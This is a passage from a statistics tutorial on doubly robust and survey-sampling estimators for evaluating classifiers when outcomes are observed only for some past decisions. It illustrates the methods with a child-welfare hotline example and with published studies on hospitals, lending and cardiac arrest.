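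The combined weight for each type is the number of new calls divided by the number of labelled old ones, which is 500/60 for type 3. An evaluator could therefore train one classifier to tell new cases from labelled old cases and use its odds that a case is new as the weight. The old cases without labels are not necessary, though they help if the two separate probabilities are easier to model.

The estimate needs exchangeability and positivity for the labels at the old site. Outcomes given X must also have the same distribution at both sites, and no kind of case can be vastly more common in the new population than in the old one.

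Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions at American hospitals. They trained a model on patients from one hospital with average demographics, then estimated its error at three others: one with younger patients and more African-American patients, one with more Caucasian patients, and one with older patients. In one set of experiments, they used real covariates but simulated the outcomes and the missing labels, so they knew the true error. About 30% of the old patients had labels, and the oldest were less likely to have one.

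The doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for population overstated the error at every hospital, and the overstatement grew as labelling depended more on age. Correcting only for labels was accurate when the old and new hospitals were the same, but biased otherwise. The paper's "plug-in" estimate, which is actually a form of inverse probability weighting, makes both corrections without a loss model and was also biased.

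The doubly robust method had a smaller advantage in total error, which combines bias and noise. The population-only method roughly matched it at the hospital with younger patients, and the labels-only method roughly matched it at the hospital with more Caucasian patients. At the hospital with older patients, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

Two features of the design limit what these comparisons can establish. First, selection was mild. By the formulas in the appendix, even the strongest selection setting lowers the chance of a label only from roughly 31% for most patients to about 25% for those in their eighties. Second, the population-only estimator's correction was about a third of the proper size, because it compares the new patients with all the old ones but sums residuals over only the labelled ones. A version that compared new patients with labelled old patients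 would be almost the same as the proposed estimator.

The researchers then used real laboratory results as outcomes: high levels of BNP (a sign of cardiac stress), troponin-I (heart damage) and creatine kinase (muscle damage), and low blood oxygen. Each label exists only if a doctor ordered the test within the first 12 or 24 hours. For BNP at two of the hospitals and low oxygen at one, the labels-only method estimated a significantly lower error than the combined method did, which made the model appear to transfer better between hospitals. In some other comparisons, such as troponin-I at the hospital with more Caucasian patients, the methods roughly agreed. In others, such as creatine kinase and low oxygen at the hospital with younger patients, the population-only method differed from the combined one, so correcting for the missing labels changed the expected error or how confident an evaluator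 could be in it.

In the hospital data, the true error is unknown and exchangeability is doubtful. The model's covariates were demographics, admission details and the type of unit. Doctors order a troponin test when something about the patient makes them suspect a heart problem, and these covariates may not capture what prompted the suspicion. Ulichney and Coston note that unmeasured severity can make the method fail.

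They also broke each assumption on purpose in separate simulations:

- When a hidden variable affected both labelling and outcomes, every method became more biased as its influence grew. The combined estimate and the weighting estimate held up best while the influence was mild or moderate.
- When outcomes followed a different pattern in the new population, every method again became more biased, and those two did best.
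- When part of the old population had no labels at all, the combined estimate stayed unbiased. The unlabelled part was the low end of the old population, while the main simulations shift the new population towards the high end. If this test did the same, few new cases needed the missing labels.
- When the new population contained cases that were rare in the old one, the combined estimate had the least bias and the lowest total error.

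The first two results are the most worrying because neither problem is visible in the records. In a related simulation, the labels-only method seemed to improve as the populations moved apart, but only because its error estimate started too high and stayed constant while the true error rose to that level. A small bias at one setting is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

### Searching for the groups a model fails

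The COMPAS analysis compared two groups that the researchers had chosen in advance. Neher and Wolfson instead use doubly robust estimates of Y⁰ to search the data for groups. Their method sorts patients by one characteristic, such as age, and computes running totals of the estimated outcomes and the predicted risks, each as a share of its overall total. If the gap between the two running totals is larger than it is after random shuffling, the method splits the patients where the gap is largest and repeats the search within each part.

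In six models that predict death after a heart attack, built from GUSTO-I trial data, the method consistently found differences by age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class (a grading of heart failure). In simulations, its false alarm rate was about equal to its significance level.

Because the method compares shares, it detects only differences between patients. It would miss a model whose scores were twice as high as they should be for every patient. An evaluator would still need a calibration curve built from φ to detect this error.

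### Comparing estimates with outcomes that someone recorded

Researchers can test the method on real data by hiding labels they have. Zou and colleagues did this with Portuguese wines, using density to tell red from white. The wines that kept their labels gave an AUC of 0.790, the corrected estimate was 0.772, and the full set of labels gave 0.775. The correction also reduced the standard error from 0.015 to 0.008. But researchers who hide labels themselves know why they are missing, which may not be true of labels that depend on past decisions. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the case of a caseworker who acts on something learned in conversation and never logs it.

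When past decisions depend on facts missing from the data, a counterfactual evaluation can make a good model look bad. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a warning sign. Counterfactual estimates made one of its models look miscalibrated, in the same direction with every estimator and in both groups of patients. When the researchers used the same assumptions to estimate treatment effects, the effects came out reversed. They suspected confounding that would also distort the counterfactual outcomes. An evaluator can run this check wherever trials have established what a treatment does, though a correct treatment effect would not prove that the estimates of Y⁰ are right for every kind of patient.

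A direct test would need Y⁰ for a random sample of the cases where it is normally missing. A hospital could run the troponin test on randomly chosen patients whose doctors had not ordered it, and compare the model's error among them with the error the doubly robust method predicted. A child-welfare agency would have to leave randomly chosen families uninvestigated, including some whose calls suggest that a child is in danger. Its duty to respond rules that out, so the estimate for the hotline's riskiest calls will still depend on the assumptions.

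## How the estimate goes wrong and how to detect it

The worked example is easier than most real data because it meets three conditions. Workers left some calls of every type uninvestigated, the records contain everything the workers acted on, and each family's outcome depends only on the decision about that family. When one of these conditions fails, the doubly robust estimate can be far off even though the code runs without an error. Only some of these failures can be detected from the records.

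### Thin overlap and extreme weights

Suppose workers had screened out 2% of group 3 calls instead of 20%. Six calls would then stand for 300, each with a weight of 50. For each of these calls, φ would be 20.6 if the family came back and −29.4 if it did not, compared with 2.6 and −2.4 at the 20% rate. The standard error of E[Y⁰] would rise from 0.024 to 0.062, and group 3 would account for 94% of the variance. A different outcome for one of the six families would move the estimate by 0.05.

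The standard error can also be small when the estimate is wrong. About one time in 21, all six families come back. An outcome model fitted to those calls predicts a rate of 1 for group 3, so every residual in that group is zero. The evaluator then reports 0.43 with a standard error of 0.018, although the true value is 0.31.

It is therefore safer to check the weights before looking at the outcomes. A useful summary is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w = 1/(1 − π̂) for the T = 0 cases. In the original data, it is 385 for the 530 screened-out calls. With only six calls from group 3, it is 62 for 476 calls, and 23 for the flagged calls alone, which determine precision.

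The weights should also make the screened-out calls resemble all the calls, which is called covariate balance. If the evaluator wrongly sets the propensity to 0.5 for everyone, the weights add up to 1,060, close to the correct total of 1,000, but the weighted calls are 60% type 1, 28% type 2 and 11% type 3, when the true shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Balance has to hold for combinations and transformations of the covariates too, and checking it can't detect imbalance in facts missing from X.

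Trimming removes every case whose estimated propensity exceeds a limit, regardless of what the workers decided. A limit of 0.95 would remove all of group 3, and the standard error of the mean would fall to 0.019. The estimate would then describe only the other 700 calls, which have a bad outcome rate of 0.186. Among them the classifier has a TPR of 0.692, an FPR of 0.368 and a precision of 0.30, compared with 0.871, 0.478 and 0.45 for all calls. An agency could easily mistake one set of figures for the other, so the evaluator should describe the trimmed cases next to the results.

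Dropping only the six screened-out calls would be a mistake, because the 294 investigated calls would stay in the sample with nothing to represent them. IPW would then give 0.13, as if no group 3 family would come back. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, advise against removing such cases because they carry the best information about the unobserved cases.

Clipping keeps all the cases but caps the weights. With a cap of 20 and the right outcome model, the estimate stays unbiased and its standard error falls from 0.062 to 0.028. With the model that predicts 0.2 for everyone, the capped correction removes only 40% of the error in group 3, and the estimate is 0.238, about two standard errors too low. Clipping therefore weakens the protection against a wrong outcome model where few outcomes are available to check that model. An evaluator can repeat the estimate with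 several caps. If it drifts steadily as the cap rises, the outcome model is probably wrong where overlap is thin.

### Estimates that stay between 0 and 1

Large weights can produce impossible estimates. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran a simulation by Kang and Schafer and found, in a sample of 1,000, a case whose estimated chance of being seen was below 1 in 17,000. If the outcome had been binary and that case had been a yes, the IPW estimate of the proportion of yeses would have been above 17.

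Dividing the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by n keeps the IPW estimate between the smallest and largest observed outcomes. The same change to the residual term of the doubly robust estimate only keeps that estimate between −2 and 2. Robins and colleagues also show that, with known propensities, no estimator of the average of a yes-or-no outcome can be unbiased and always stay in range. They would give up unbiasedness when the weights vary a lot.

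Targeted maximum likelihood, which van der Laan and Rubin developed in 2006, puts the correction inside the outcome model:

1. Fit μ̂₀ and π̂ as before, and compute H = 1/(1 − π̂) for every case.
2. Among the T = 0 cases, fit a logistic regression of Y on H with no intercept, holding logit(μ̂₀) fixed as an offset. The regression has one coefficient, ε.
3. Update every prediction to μ̂₀*, where logit(μ̂₀*) = logit(μ̂₀) + εH.
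4. Average μ̂₀* over all cases.

The weighted residuals then sum to zero, as in the regression version by Scharfstein and colleagues, so the updated plug-in estimate is doubly robust and stays between 0 and 1. In the original hotline data, with the constant prediction of 0.2 and the correct propensities, ε is 0.217. The predictions for the three groups become 0.247, 0.279 and 0.425, which average 0.31.

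This version correctly estimates only the overall mean. The updated predictions put 211 re-referrals among the flagged calls instead of 270, which would give a TPR of 0.681. Adding Ŷ·H as a second covariate in step 2 makes the weighted residuals of the flagged calls sum to zero on their own, and the TPR returns to 0.871. Software that targets an average outcome or a treatment effect does not add this covariate by default.

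A more stable variant uses H as a regression weight instead of a covariate, so an H of 50 does not enter any prediction directly. Weighted regression works on the same principle, fitting the whole outcome model with those weights. None of these methods adds information. With six screened-out calls in group 3, the standard error of that group's rate is 0.2 whichever method the evaluator uses, and only more observed outcomes would reduce it.

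### When both nuisance models are wrong

When both models were wrong, the estimate in the hotline example was 0.214 instead of 0.31. The error was moderate because no weight exceeded 2. Kang and Schafer tested a harder setting, in which both models are slightly wrong and a few cases have a tiny chance of being seen.

Each simulated case has four independent standard normal variables, z₁ to z₄. The outcome is 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7(z₂ + z₃ + z₄) plus noise, and the probability of observing it is a logistic function of −z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.25z₃ − 0.1z₄. Half the outcomes are missing. The true mean is 210, while the mean of the observed outcomes is 200. The analyst receives only four nonlinear transformations of the z variables, such as exp(z₁/2), and uses them to fit a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the propensity. Both models are wrong, but their fitted values have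 a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models.

Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples at each of two sizes. With both models wrong, the errors were:

| Method | Average error, n = 1,000 | Root-mean-square error, n = 1,000 | Median absolute error, n = 1,000 | Root-mean-square error, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (linear regression) | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 | 3.26 |
| IPW, weights normalised | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 | 8.35 |
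| Doubly robust (average of φ) | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 | 12.96 |
| Weighted regression | −2.99 | 3.33 | 2.98 | 3.83 |
| Regression with indicators for fifths of the propensity | −1.49 | 2.10 | 1.56 | 3.51 |
| Regression with the inverse propensity as a covariate | −7,527 | 230,000 | 5.75 | 130,000 |

The doubly robust estimate was usually more accurate than the unadjusted estimate, which was off by 10. But in a few samples, one very large weight multiplied the outcome model's error and made the estimate very inaccurate. This problem was worse in larger samples because they were more likely to contain such a case. When either model was right, the root-mean-square error of the doubly robust estimate at n = 1,000 was at most 1.75.

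Weighted regression avoided the very large errors, but its bias was twice its standard deviation, so an ordinary confidence interval would miss the true value about half the time. It was also less accurate than plain regression. In this simulation, every correction based on the wrong propensities tended to move the plug-in estimate away from the true value.

The usual checks showed little sign of a problem. In a typical sample of 200, the outcome regression had an R² of 0.81, its residual plot showed no obvious pattern, and a standard test of the logistic model found nothing wrong. But when Kang and Schafer plotted the outcome model's residuals against the estimated propensity on the logit scale, a smooth curve showed that the predictions were slightly low in the middle and slightly high at the extremes. An evaluator can draw this plot from any set of held-out folds to see whether the outcome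 model's errors vary with the estimated propensity, which matters for the estimate.

Robins and colleagues objected that the simulation favoured the plug-in. They reran it with the seen and unseen cases swapped, so that analysts observed exactly the outcomes that had been missing. The plug-in was now worse than every doubly robust candidate in both bias and mean squared error. They also pointed out that Robins and Wang had warned in 2000 that filling in missing values from an outcome model may be better than a doubly robust estimate when the weights are highly variable.

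They add that the linear plug-in is itself doubly robust, under an unusual propensity model. If the true inverse propensity is a linear combination of the covariates, the least-squares residuals weighted by it sum to zero, so the correction changes nothing. Kang and Schafer's results therefore compare doubly robust estimates that rely on different propensity models.

Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, describe the disagreement as part of a longer one between a "likelihood-oriented" school and a "weighting-based" school. The swapped simulation supports neither school's estimator as a default, because an analyst with real data can't tell which version of the problem applies. When the weights are highly variable, Robins and colleagues recommend either not estimating the mean or reporting how the estimate changes across several nuisance models.

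Testa and colleagues propose a safeguard for this situation. They split the doubly robust estimate into three parts, and it lies between the plug-in and IPW estimates whenever one of those parts, the average of the weighted predictions, does. Their method therefore clips that average to the range between the two estimates, widened on each side by a slack δ. The error is then at most the larger of the plug-in and IPW errors, plus δ, however wrong the models are. If either model is right, the estimate still converges to the true value.

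In a rerun of the Kang and Schafer design with 1,000 cases and both models wrong, clipping cut the doubly robust estimate's root-mean-square error from 77.6 to 2.2, compared with 1.7 for the plug-in and 11.1 for IPW. The nominal 95% interval covered the truth 97% of the time, compared with 72% for the standard doubly robust interval. Both intervals had an average width of 43.5, about ten times that of the plug-in interval, so the 97% coverage was partly due to width.

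The slack, δ, also matters more than the headline result suggests. Testa and colleagues recommend δ = σ·log(n)/n^(1/4) by default, where σ is the scale of the outcome. If σ is the standard deviation, the default is about 45 for the simulated outcomes at n = 1,000, which would leave most of the bad estimates unchanged. The simulation must have used a much smaller value. For the hotline's yes-or-no outcome, the default is 0.57, so the range would nearly always include every possible value. Setting δ to zero gives real protection but sometimes clips a good estimate.

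Testa and colleagues also applied the method to the levels of 270 peptides in people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The number of significant differences rose from 55 to 67. They did not correct for multiple testing, and about 13 of the 270 tests would be significant by chance if the disease had no effect. The extra findings are therefore weak evidence that the clipped estimates are more accurate.

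Clipping limits the error but doesn't remove it. In the hotline example with both models wrong, the weighted-prediction estimate (0.212) already lies between the plug-in (0.20) and IPW (0.226) estimates, so clipping changes nothing, and the true value is outside that range. The three estimates are close because both wrong models ignore call type. Large gaps between the estimates are a warning sign, but agreement is reassuring only if the models use different learners and have passed the balance and residual checks. Either check would have exposed the problem here. The observed re-referral rates for the three call types are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but the outcome model predicts 0.2 for all of them.

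### Hidden confounding

If workers acted on something that nobody recorded, better nuisance models only bring the estimate closer to the wrong number.

An agency that assigns calls to workers at random can sometimes detect the problem in its records. Suppose lenient workers screen out 30% of type 3 calls and strict workers screen out 10%. If call type captures everything relevant, about 60% of the families screened out by each group should come back. If only 40% of those screened out by strict workers come back, those workers were probably picking out the safer families using information missing from the data. Similar rates are weaker evidence for exchangeability than different rates are against it, because differences in the workers' judgement could cancel out.

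Most evaluators can't rule out hidden confounding, but they can ask how much of it would change their conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) provide a method for this in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. They revised the paper in 2024, and Rambachan (2026) lists it as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*.

They put a limit on the difference between the unseen and the seen rates of bad outcomes at each X:

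δ(X) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | X, T = 1) − P(Y⁰ = 1 | X, T = 0)

Exchangeability means δ(X) is zero everywhere. In general, the true rate at X is μ₀(X) + π(X)δ(X), because the difference applies only to the share of cases with T = 1. Other sensitivity analyses limit how strongly a hidden factor influenced past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues consider this limit harder to assess when judges, doctors or managers made the decisions.

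A simple way to limit δ is to assume that the unseen rate is between Γ_low and Γ_high times the seen rate. Suppose call workers can hear danger in a caller's voice, so that investigated families are at least as risky as screened-out families of the same type, but at most 1.5 times as risky. Then Γ_low = 1 and Γ_high = 1.5. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Find the unseen rates. They run from 0.1 to 0.15 in group 1, from 0.3 to 0.45 in group 2 and from 0.6 to 0.9 in group 3.
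2. Add the expected re-referrals among investigated calls to those on record. The totals are 40 to 44 in group 1, 90 to 112.5 in group 2 and 180 to 252 in group 3.
3. Choose the values within those ranges that make the error rate as large or as small as possible.

The third step is easy for precision because only the numerator is uncertain. The TPR is highest when hidden risk is concentrated among the flagged calls, 364.5/(364.5 + 40) = 0.901, and lowest when it is concentrated among the unflagged calls, 270/(270 + 44) = 0.860. Dividing the separate limits of the numerator and the denominator would give a range from 0.66 to 1.18, which includes impossible values above 1.

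| Measure | Exchangeability | Γ from 1 to 1.5 | No assumption about unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[Y⁰] | 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.409 | 0.113 to 0.583 |
| TPR | 0.871 | 0.860 to 0.901 | 0.420 to 0.936 |
| FPR | 0.478 | 0.395 to 0.481 | 0.260 to 0.643 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.608 | 0.135 to 0.785 |

To estimate these limits, Rambachan and colleagues use a second pseudo-outcome for the unseen part:

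ψ = Tμ₀(X) + (1 − T)(Y − μ₀(X)) · π(X)/(1 − π(X))

In the formula φ = (1 − T)Y + ψ, the first term is the bad outcomes on record and ψ is an estimate of the unseen ones. Replacing ψ with Γ_high·ψ gives the upper limit for each case, and replacing it with Γ_low·ψ gives the lower limit. The limits on precision, calibration and squared error are then simple averages, with valid confidence intervals under the usual n^(1/4) condition.

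Rambachan and colleagues find the limits on the TPR and FPR by optimising a ratio of two linear functions, which a standard transformation turns into a linear program. They do not prove a confidence interval for these limits. The error of the limits includes the full error of an estimated rate function as well as a product of two errors, so they can converge more slowly. In simulations with 500 cases, the estimated limits on the TPR were still within 0.004 of the truth on average. With a yes-or-no label that X determines, an evaluator can skip the optimisation, because the best choice is always one extreme for flagged cases and the other for unflagged ones. The limit is then a ratio of two averages, and the influence values for a ratio apply.

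Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third became loans, and 2.0% of those defaulted within five months. If the bank's records captured everything relevant, a benchmark credit score had an AUC of 0.637. Allowing unfunded applicants to be up to 1.5 times as likely to default widened the estimate to a range of 0.575 to 0.705.

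The score's squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. Rambachan and colleagues found that this gap could vanish only if unfunded applicants defaulted at least 1.69 times as often as funded ones with the same recorded characteristics. They call this smallest sufficient value of Γ_high the breakdown value. Both squared errors are oddly large, since at a default rate of 2%, predicting zero for everyone would give an error of 0.02. Either the scores were far too high or the test sample contained many more defaults.

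In the hotline example, the estimated FPR was 0.455 in the north district and 0.500 in the south. With Γ_low = 1, the breakdown value for that gap is 1.37, so moderate hidden confounding could erase it. This value is for the worst case, in which the extra risk falls on unflagged calls in the north and on flagged calls in the south.

The evaluator can't estimate Γ from the records, but can get a sense of its scale by hiding a recorded covariate and calculating what Γ would have been without it. If nobody had recorded call type, the seen re-referral rate would be 0.213 and the unseen rate 0.419, a ratio of 1.97. A hidden fact much weaker than call type would therefore be enough to reach the breakdown value of 1.37.

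An analyst can use other information instead of guessing Γ. A bank may know whether a refused applicant defaulted on another product, such as a credit card, and can assume that this proxy is as informative for refused applicants as for accepted ones. If calls are assigned to workers at random, the analyst can also put limits on the outcome rate without assuming anything about the workers' reasons. For example, if a lenient worker screens out 30% of type 3 calls and 60% of those families come back, then between 18% and 88% of all type 3 families would come back without an investigation.

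### Cases whose outcome nobody ever sees

If workers investigate every group 3 call, no weight exists for that group and the correction is zero there. The software may still return an estimate, because an outcome model fitted only to groups 1 and 2 might give group 3 the rate of its nearest neighbour, 0.3. The estimate would then be 0.22 with a small standard error. A smooth propensity model can also hide the problem by estimating the probability of investigation as 0.97 instead of 1, so the evaluator should count the seen cases of each kind.

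Without an assumption about group 3, the TPR could be anywhere from 0.692 to 0.907 and the precision anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65. Narrowing these ranges requires information from outside the records.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues use doctors' judgements about outcomes that were never observed. They want to predict which of 2,497 patients admitted to hospital after a cardiac arrest would recover if treatment continued. For 1,429 of them this cannot be known, because doctors withdrew life support or another crisis, such as organ failure, intervened before the outcome was clear. Doctors withdraw support when they expect a poor recovery, so the missing outcomes are concentrated among the patients for whom a prediction matters most.

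Counting all these patients as failures to recover would train a model to predict when doctors withdraw treatment. Shen and colleagues also doubt that weighting can fix this, since doctors may have acted on things they noticed at the bedside. Instead they use assessments from earlier clinical research. Three to five experts read an anonymised summary of each uncertain case and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more likely than not.

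For these patients, Shen and colleagues measure how closely a model's probabilities agree with the experts' estimates, and they use the standard measures for patients with known outcomes. Models with similar AUCs on the known outcomes made substantially different predictions for the uncertain patients. When Shen and colleagues trained their own model to agree more with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes, so choosing a model requires deciding how much to trust the experts.

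This approach uses experts' beliefs in place of outcomes. If experts thought that between 50% and 70% of group 3 families would come back, the hotline classifier's TPR would be between 0.857 and 0.882 and its precision between 0.40 and 0.50. These ranges are much narrower, but no weighted residual can correct the experts' estimates, so an error of 0.1 in their rate for group 3 changes the overall average by 0.03. Agreement among experts is limited evidence that they are right, because they may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment. An evaluator can test the experts by including cases with known outcomes, but experts who are right about those patients may still be wrong about the others.

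A related proposal uses experts' past decisions instead of their opinions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail on selective labels even when no relevant variable is unobserved, and suggest adding labels where experts decide consistently. But consistent decisions may come from a rule or a shared bias as easily as from accurate prediction. Treating every always-investigated call as a true positive would put precision at 0.65, the top of the possible range, when the true figure is 0.45.

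### Interference and misrecorded outcomes

The figure of 310 re-referrals is for a world in which workers investigate nobody, but in the recorded data they investigated 470 families. If investigators have limited time, fewer investigations might free staff to help families through other services, and the re-referral rate of uninvestigated families might fall. The doubly robust estimate would then still describe what happens when workers don't investigate a single family under the present workload, but not what would happen if they investigated no families at all.

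Interference is likely if the re-referral rate among screened-out calls of the same type varies with the share of other calls that the same office investigated that week. The evaluator can add this share to X, or treat the office instead of the call as the unit. The first option is suited to questions about one more or one fewer investigation, and the second requires many offices with different practices.

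The recorded outcome can also mismeasure harm. A re-referral happens only if someone calls again, and a neighbour whose first report led to nothing may not. Screening out a call would then make later harm less likely to be recorded, so even an accurate estimate of re-referrals would understate the harm to children whose calls were screened out.

Suppose each harmed family has a 75% chance of a second call, and nobody calls about families without harm. Then the true rates of harm in the three groups are 0.133, 0.4 and 0.8. The TPR stays at 0.871 because under-reporting reduces its numerator and denominator by the same factor, but the true precision is 0.60 instead of 0.45 and the true FPR is 0.409 instead of 0.478. If unflagged families are watched less closely, so that only half of the harm among them leads to a call while the rate for flagged families stays at 75%, the true TPR is 0.818.

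The evaluator can't tell from re-referral records alone how accurately they measure harm. This requires a second source, such as hospital visits for injuries, for at least a sample of families. Suppose the second source shows that, under T = 0, a share a of harmed families and a share b of other families have a recorded re-referral. If a and b are the same for everyone, replacing φ with (φ − b)/(a − b) corrects every measure. If they differ between groups, the evaluator needs separate values for each group. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues studied counterfactual prediction with mismeasured outcomes in 2023, but Rambachan and colleagues note that the method still assumes exchangeability.

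### An order for the checks

The first three checks don't require outcomes. An evaluator who finishes them before the others can change the propensity model or the trimming limit without knowing which choice makes the classifier look better.

1. Write down what the baseline decision means for one case and for all cases, and find out who records the outcome and when they would miss it.
2. Count the T = 0 cases of each kind and in each band of estimated propensity, and set aside the kinds that have none.
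3. Compute the effective sample size separately for flagged and unflagged cases, compare the weighted covariates with those of the full sample, and fix the trimming limit and the caps.
4. Plot the outcome model's held-out residuals against the estimated propensity.
5. Compare the plug-in, IPW and doubly robust estimates with a version that stays in range. If they differ by more than sampling error, go back to the nuisance models.
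6. Find the breakdown value for the conclusion the agency will act on. If hiding one ordinary covariate produces a larger Γ than that, report the range of possible error rates instead of a single figure.

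## The generalised regression estimator and labels chosen by design

An evaluator needs most of those checks because nobody knows the chance that a worker would have screened out a given call. Survey statisticians use the same formula as the doubly robust estimate, but they set the sampling probabilities before they collect data. People who evaluate AI systems can do the same when an automated judge scores every output and human reviewers also check a random sample.

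### The survey version of the formula

A survey estimates an average over a finite population, such as all the households in a country, by measuring a random sample. The sampling design sets each unit's inclusion probability, its chance of entering the sample. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson proposed dividing each sampled value by its inclusion probability, adding up the results and dividing by the population size. Other fields now call this inverse probability weighting (Wu, 2023, *Calibration Techniques for Model-based Prediction and Doubly Robust Estimation*).

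If we treat the 1,000 hotline calls as the population and the 530 screened-out calls as the sample, a call's inclusion probability is 1 − π. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is then 310 re-referrals, the same as the IPW estimate.

In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman studied the difference estimator, which assigns a known number cᵢ to every unit in the population and uses the sample to estimate how far off those numbers are:

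(1/n) [ Σ cᵢ + Σ (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − cᵢ)/(1 − π(Xᵢ)) ]

If cᵢ is the outcome model's prediction, this is the average of φ. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) prove in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* that the estimator is unbiased whatever the values of the c's. Over repeated samples, (1 − T)/(1 − π) averages 1 for every unit, so the c's in the second sum cancel those in the first on average. Wu adds that if the c's come from a correct model, the estimator is also unbiased under that model, which is the other half of double robustness.

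The numbers still affect precision. Suppose a lottery had decided each call independently, with the probabilities in the data table. The variance over repeated lotteries would be

(1/n²) Σ (Y⁰ᵢ − cᵢ)² · π(Xᵢ)/(1 − π(Xᵢ))

The standard error is 0.029 when every c is 0, which gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It falls to 0.024 when every c is 0.2, and to 0.019 when each c is the true rate for the call's type.

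The generalised regression estimator (GREG) takes its predictions, the c's, from a regression fitted to the sample, with each unit weighted by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Because the regression is fitted to the same sample, GREG is not exactly unbiased, but the bias is negligible in a large sample with few covariates. If the regression has an intercept, the weighted residuals add up to zero, so GREG equals the average prediction over the whole population.

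In the hotline data, a regression with a separate mean for each call type predicts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and GREG gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.31. Survey statisticians call this special case post-stratification, because the group means come from the sample and the group sizes from the population. A straight line fitted to the type numbers 1, 2 and 3 predicts 0.087, 0.335 and 0.583. All three predictions are wrong, but their average over the 1,000 calls is again 0.31.

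The two vocabularies match term by term:

| Survey sampling | Classifier evaluation |
|---|---|
| Finite population | All n test cases |
| Unit in the sample | Case with T = 0 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 − π |
| Design weight | 1/(1 − π) |
| Working model | Outcome model μ₀ |
| Horvitz–Thompson estimator | IPW estimate |
| Difference estimator | Average of φ |

A post on GREG in the blog series *Survey Statistics* describes the estimator as either a model's estimate corrected for its error or a Horvitz–Thompson estimate adjusted by a model. φ can be written in the same two ways, but the literatures on survey sampling and doubly robust estimation developed largely apart. In 2011, Lumley, Shaw and Dai reviewed the link between survey calibration and the estimators of Robins and colleagues. Tsiatis and Davidian (2011), in *Discussions*, called the review "long overdue".

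### Calibration weights and the estimated-weights paradox

GREG is also a weighted sum of the sampled outcomes. Each outcome's weight is its design weight times a factor g, which depends on the covariates and corrects for chance imbalances in the sample. *High-Dimensional Variance Estimation for the Generalized Regression Estimator* (Bouhadra and Dagdoug, 2026) gives the formula for g.

In the earlier case, workers happen to screen out 70 type 3 calls instead of 60, and 42 of those families come back. With a design weight of 5, the 70 calls stand for 350, although the population has only 300. The factor g is 300/350 = 0.857, so the final weight is 4.29. The estimated number of re-referrals in the group drops from 210 to 180, the correct number.

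Deville and Särndal (1992) turned this idea into a general method called calibration. The statistician chooses weights as close as possible to the design weights, such that the weighted sample reproduces known population totals. Measuring closeness by squared distance gives GREG, while other distances give other estimators, such as raking, which dates from 1940 and keeps every weight positive. The weights do not involve the outcome, so a statistical office can publish one set and use it for every question in a survey.

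Calibrating on the covariates works best when the outcome is roughly linear in them. For other cases, Wu and Sitter (2001) proposed calibrating on a model's predictions, so that the weighted predictions in the sample add up to the sum of the predictions over the population. This requires a prediction for every unit in the population, but the model can have any form.

The weight of 4.29 is also what an evaluator would get by estimating the inclusion probability from the records as 70/300. An evaluator who estimates the probability therefore gets a better answer than one who knows that the true value is 0.2. Lumley and Dai (2007), in *Survey calibration and two-phase designs*, list this among their topics as the "estimated weights" paradox. Splitting the error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate explains it:

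error = [error of the difference estimator with c = μ₀] + (1/n) Σ [(1 − Tᵢ)/(1 − π(Xᵢ)) − 1] μ₀(Xᵢ)

The second term is noise from the make-up of the sample. It is positive when the sample has too many calls of a high-risk type. Estimating the weights separately for each call type removes it, because the weighted count of each type then equals the true count. In the hotline example, this cuts the standard error from 0.029 to 0.019.

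The gain comes from the covariates, so an evaluator who knows the true probabilities can also get it by calibrating the weights or adding an outcome model. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters* (2026) simulates studies that collect cheap data on everyone and expensive data on a subsample. Raked weights gave smaller variances than plain inverse weights under every sampling strategy, and they helped most when the researchers had not optimised the choice of subsample.

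### Why known probabilities matter

If a lottery with known odds decides which outcomes are observed, the propensity error is zero. The product bias is then zero too, no matter how wrong the outcome model is or how slowly its learner converges. Each case's predictions must still come from a model fitted without that case. The lottery also rules out hidden confounding, because it does not depend on anything a worker might notice in a caller's voice.

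Every unit must have a positive chance of being selected. Dagdoug and Haziza mention web surveys that miss households without internet access, and business surveys that leave out every firm below some size. The excluded households and firms have an inclusion probability of zero, which violates positivity. Even when every unit could be selected, the standard error can be hard to estimate. In a systematic sample, such as every tenth name on a list, two neighbours on the list can never both be chosen. The estimated average is still unbiased, but the usual unbiased estimate of its variance requires every pair of units to have a positive chance of being selected together.

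Nonresponse is a bigger problem in practice. When a sampled household may refuse to answer, the probability of observing its answers is the known inclusion probability times an unknown probability of responding, so the statistician must again fit a propensity model. Dagdoug and Haziza explain that statistical offices still rarely use doubly robust methods for nonresponse because they usually adjust the weights once and apply them to many variables, whereas doubly robust estimation would need an outcome model for each variable.

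### The 1,000 cases or the wider population

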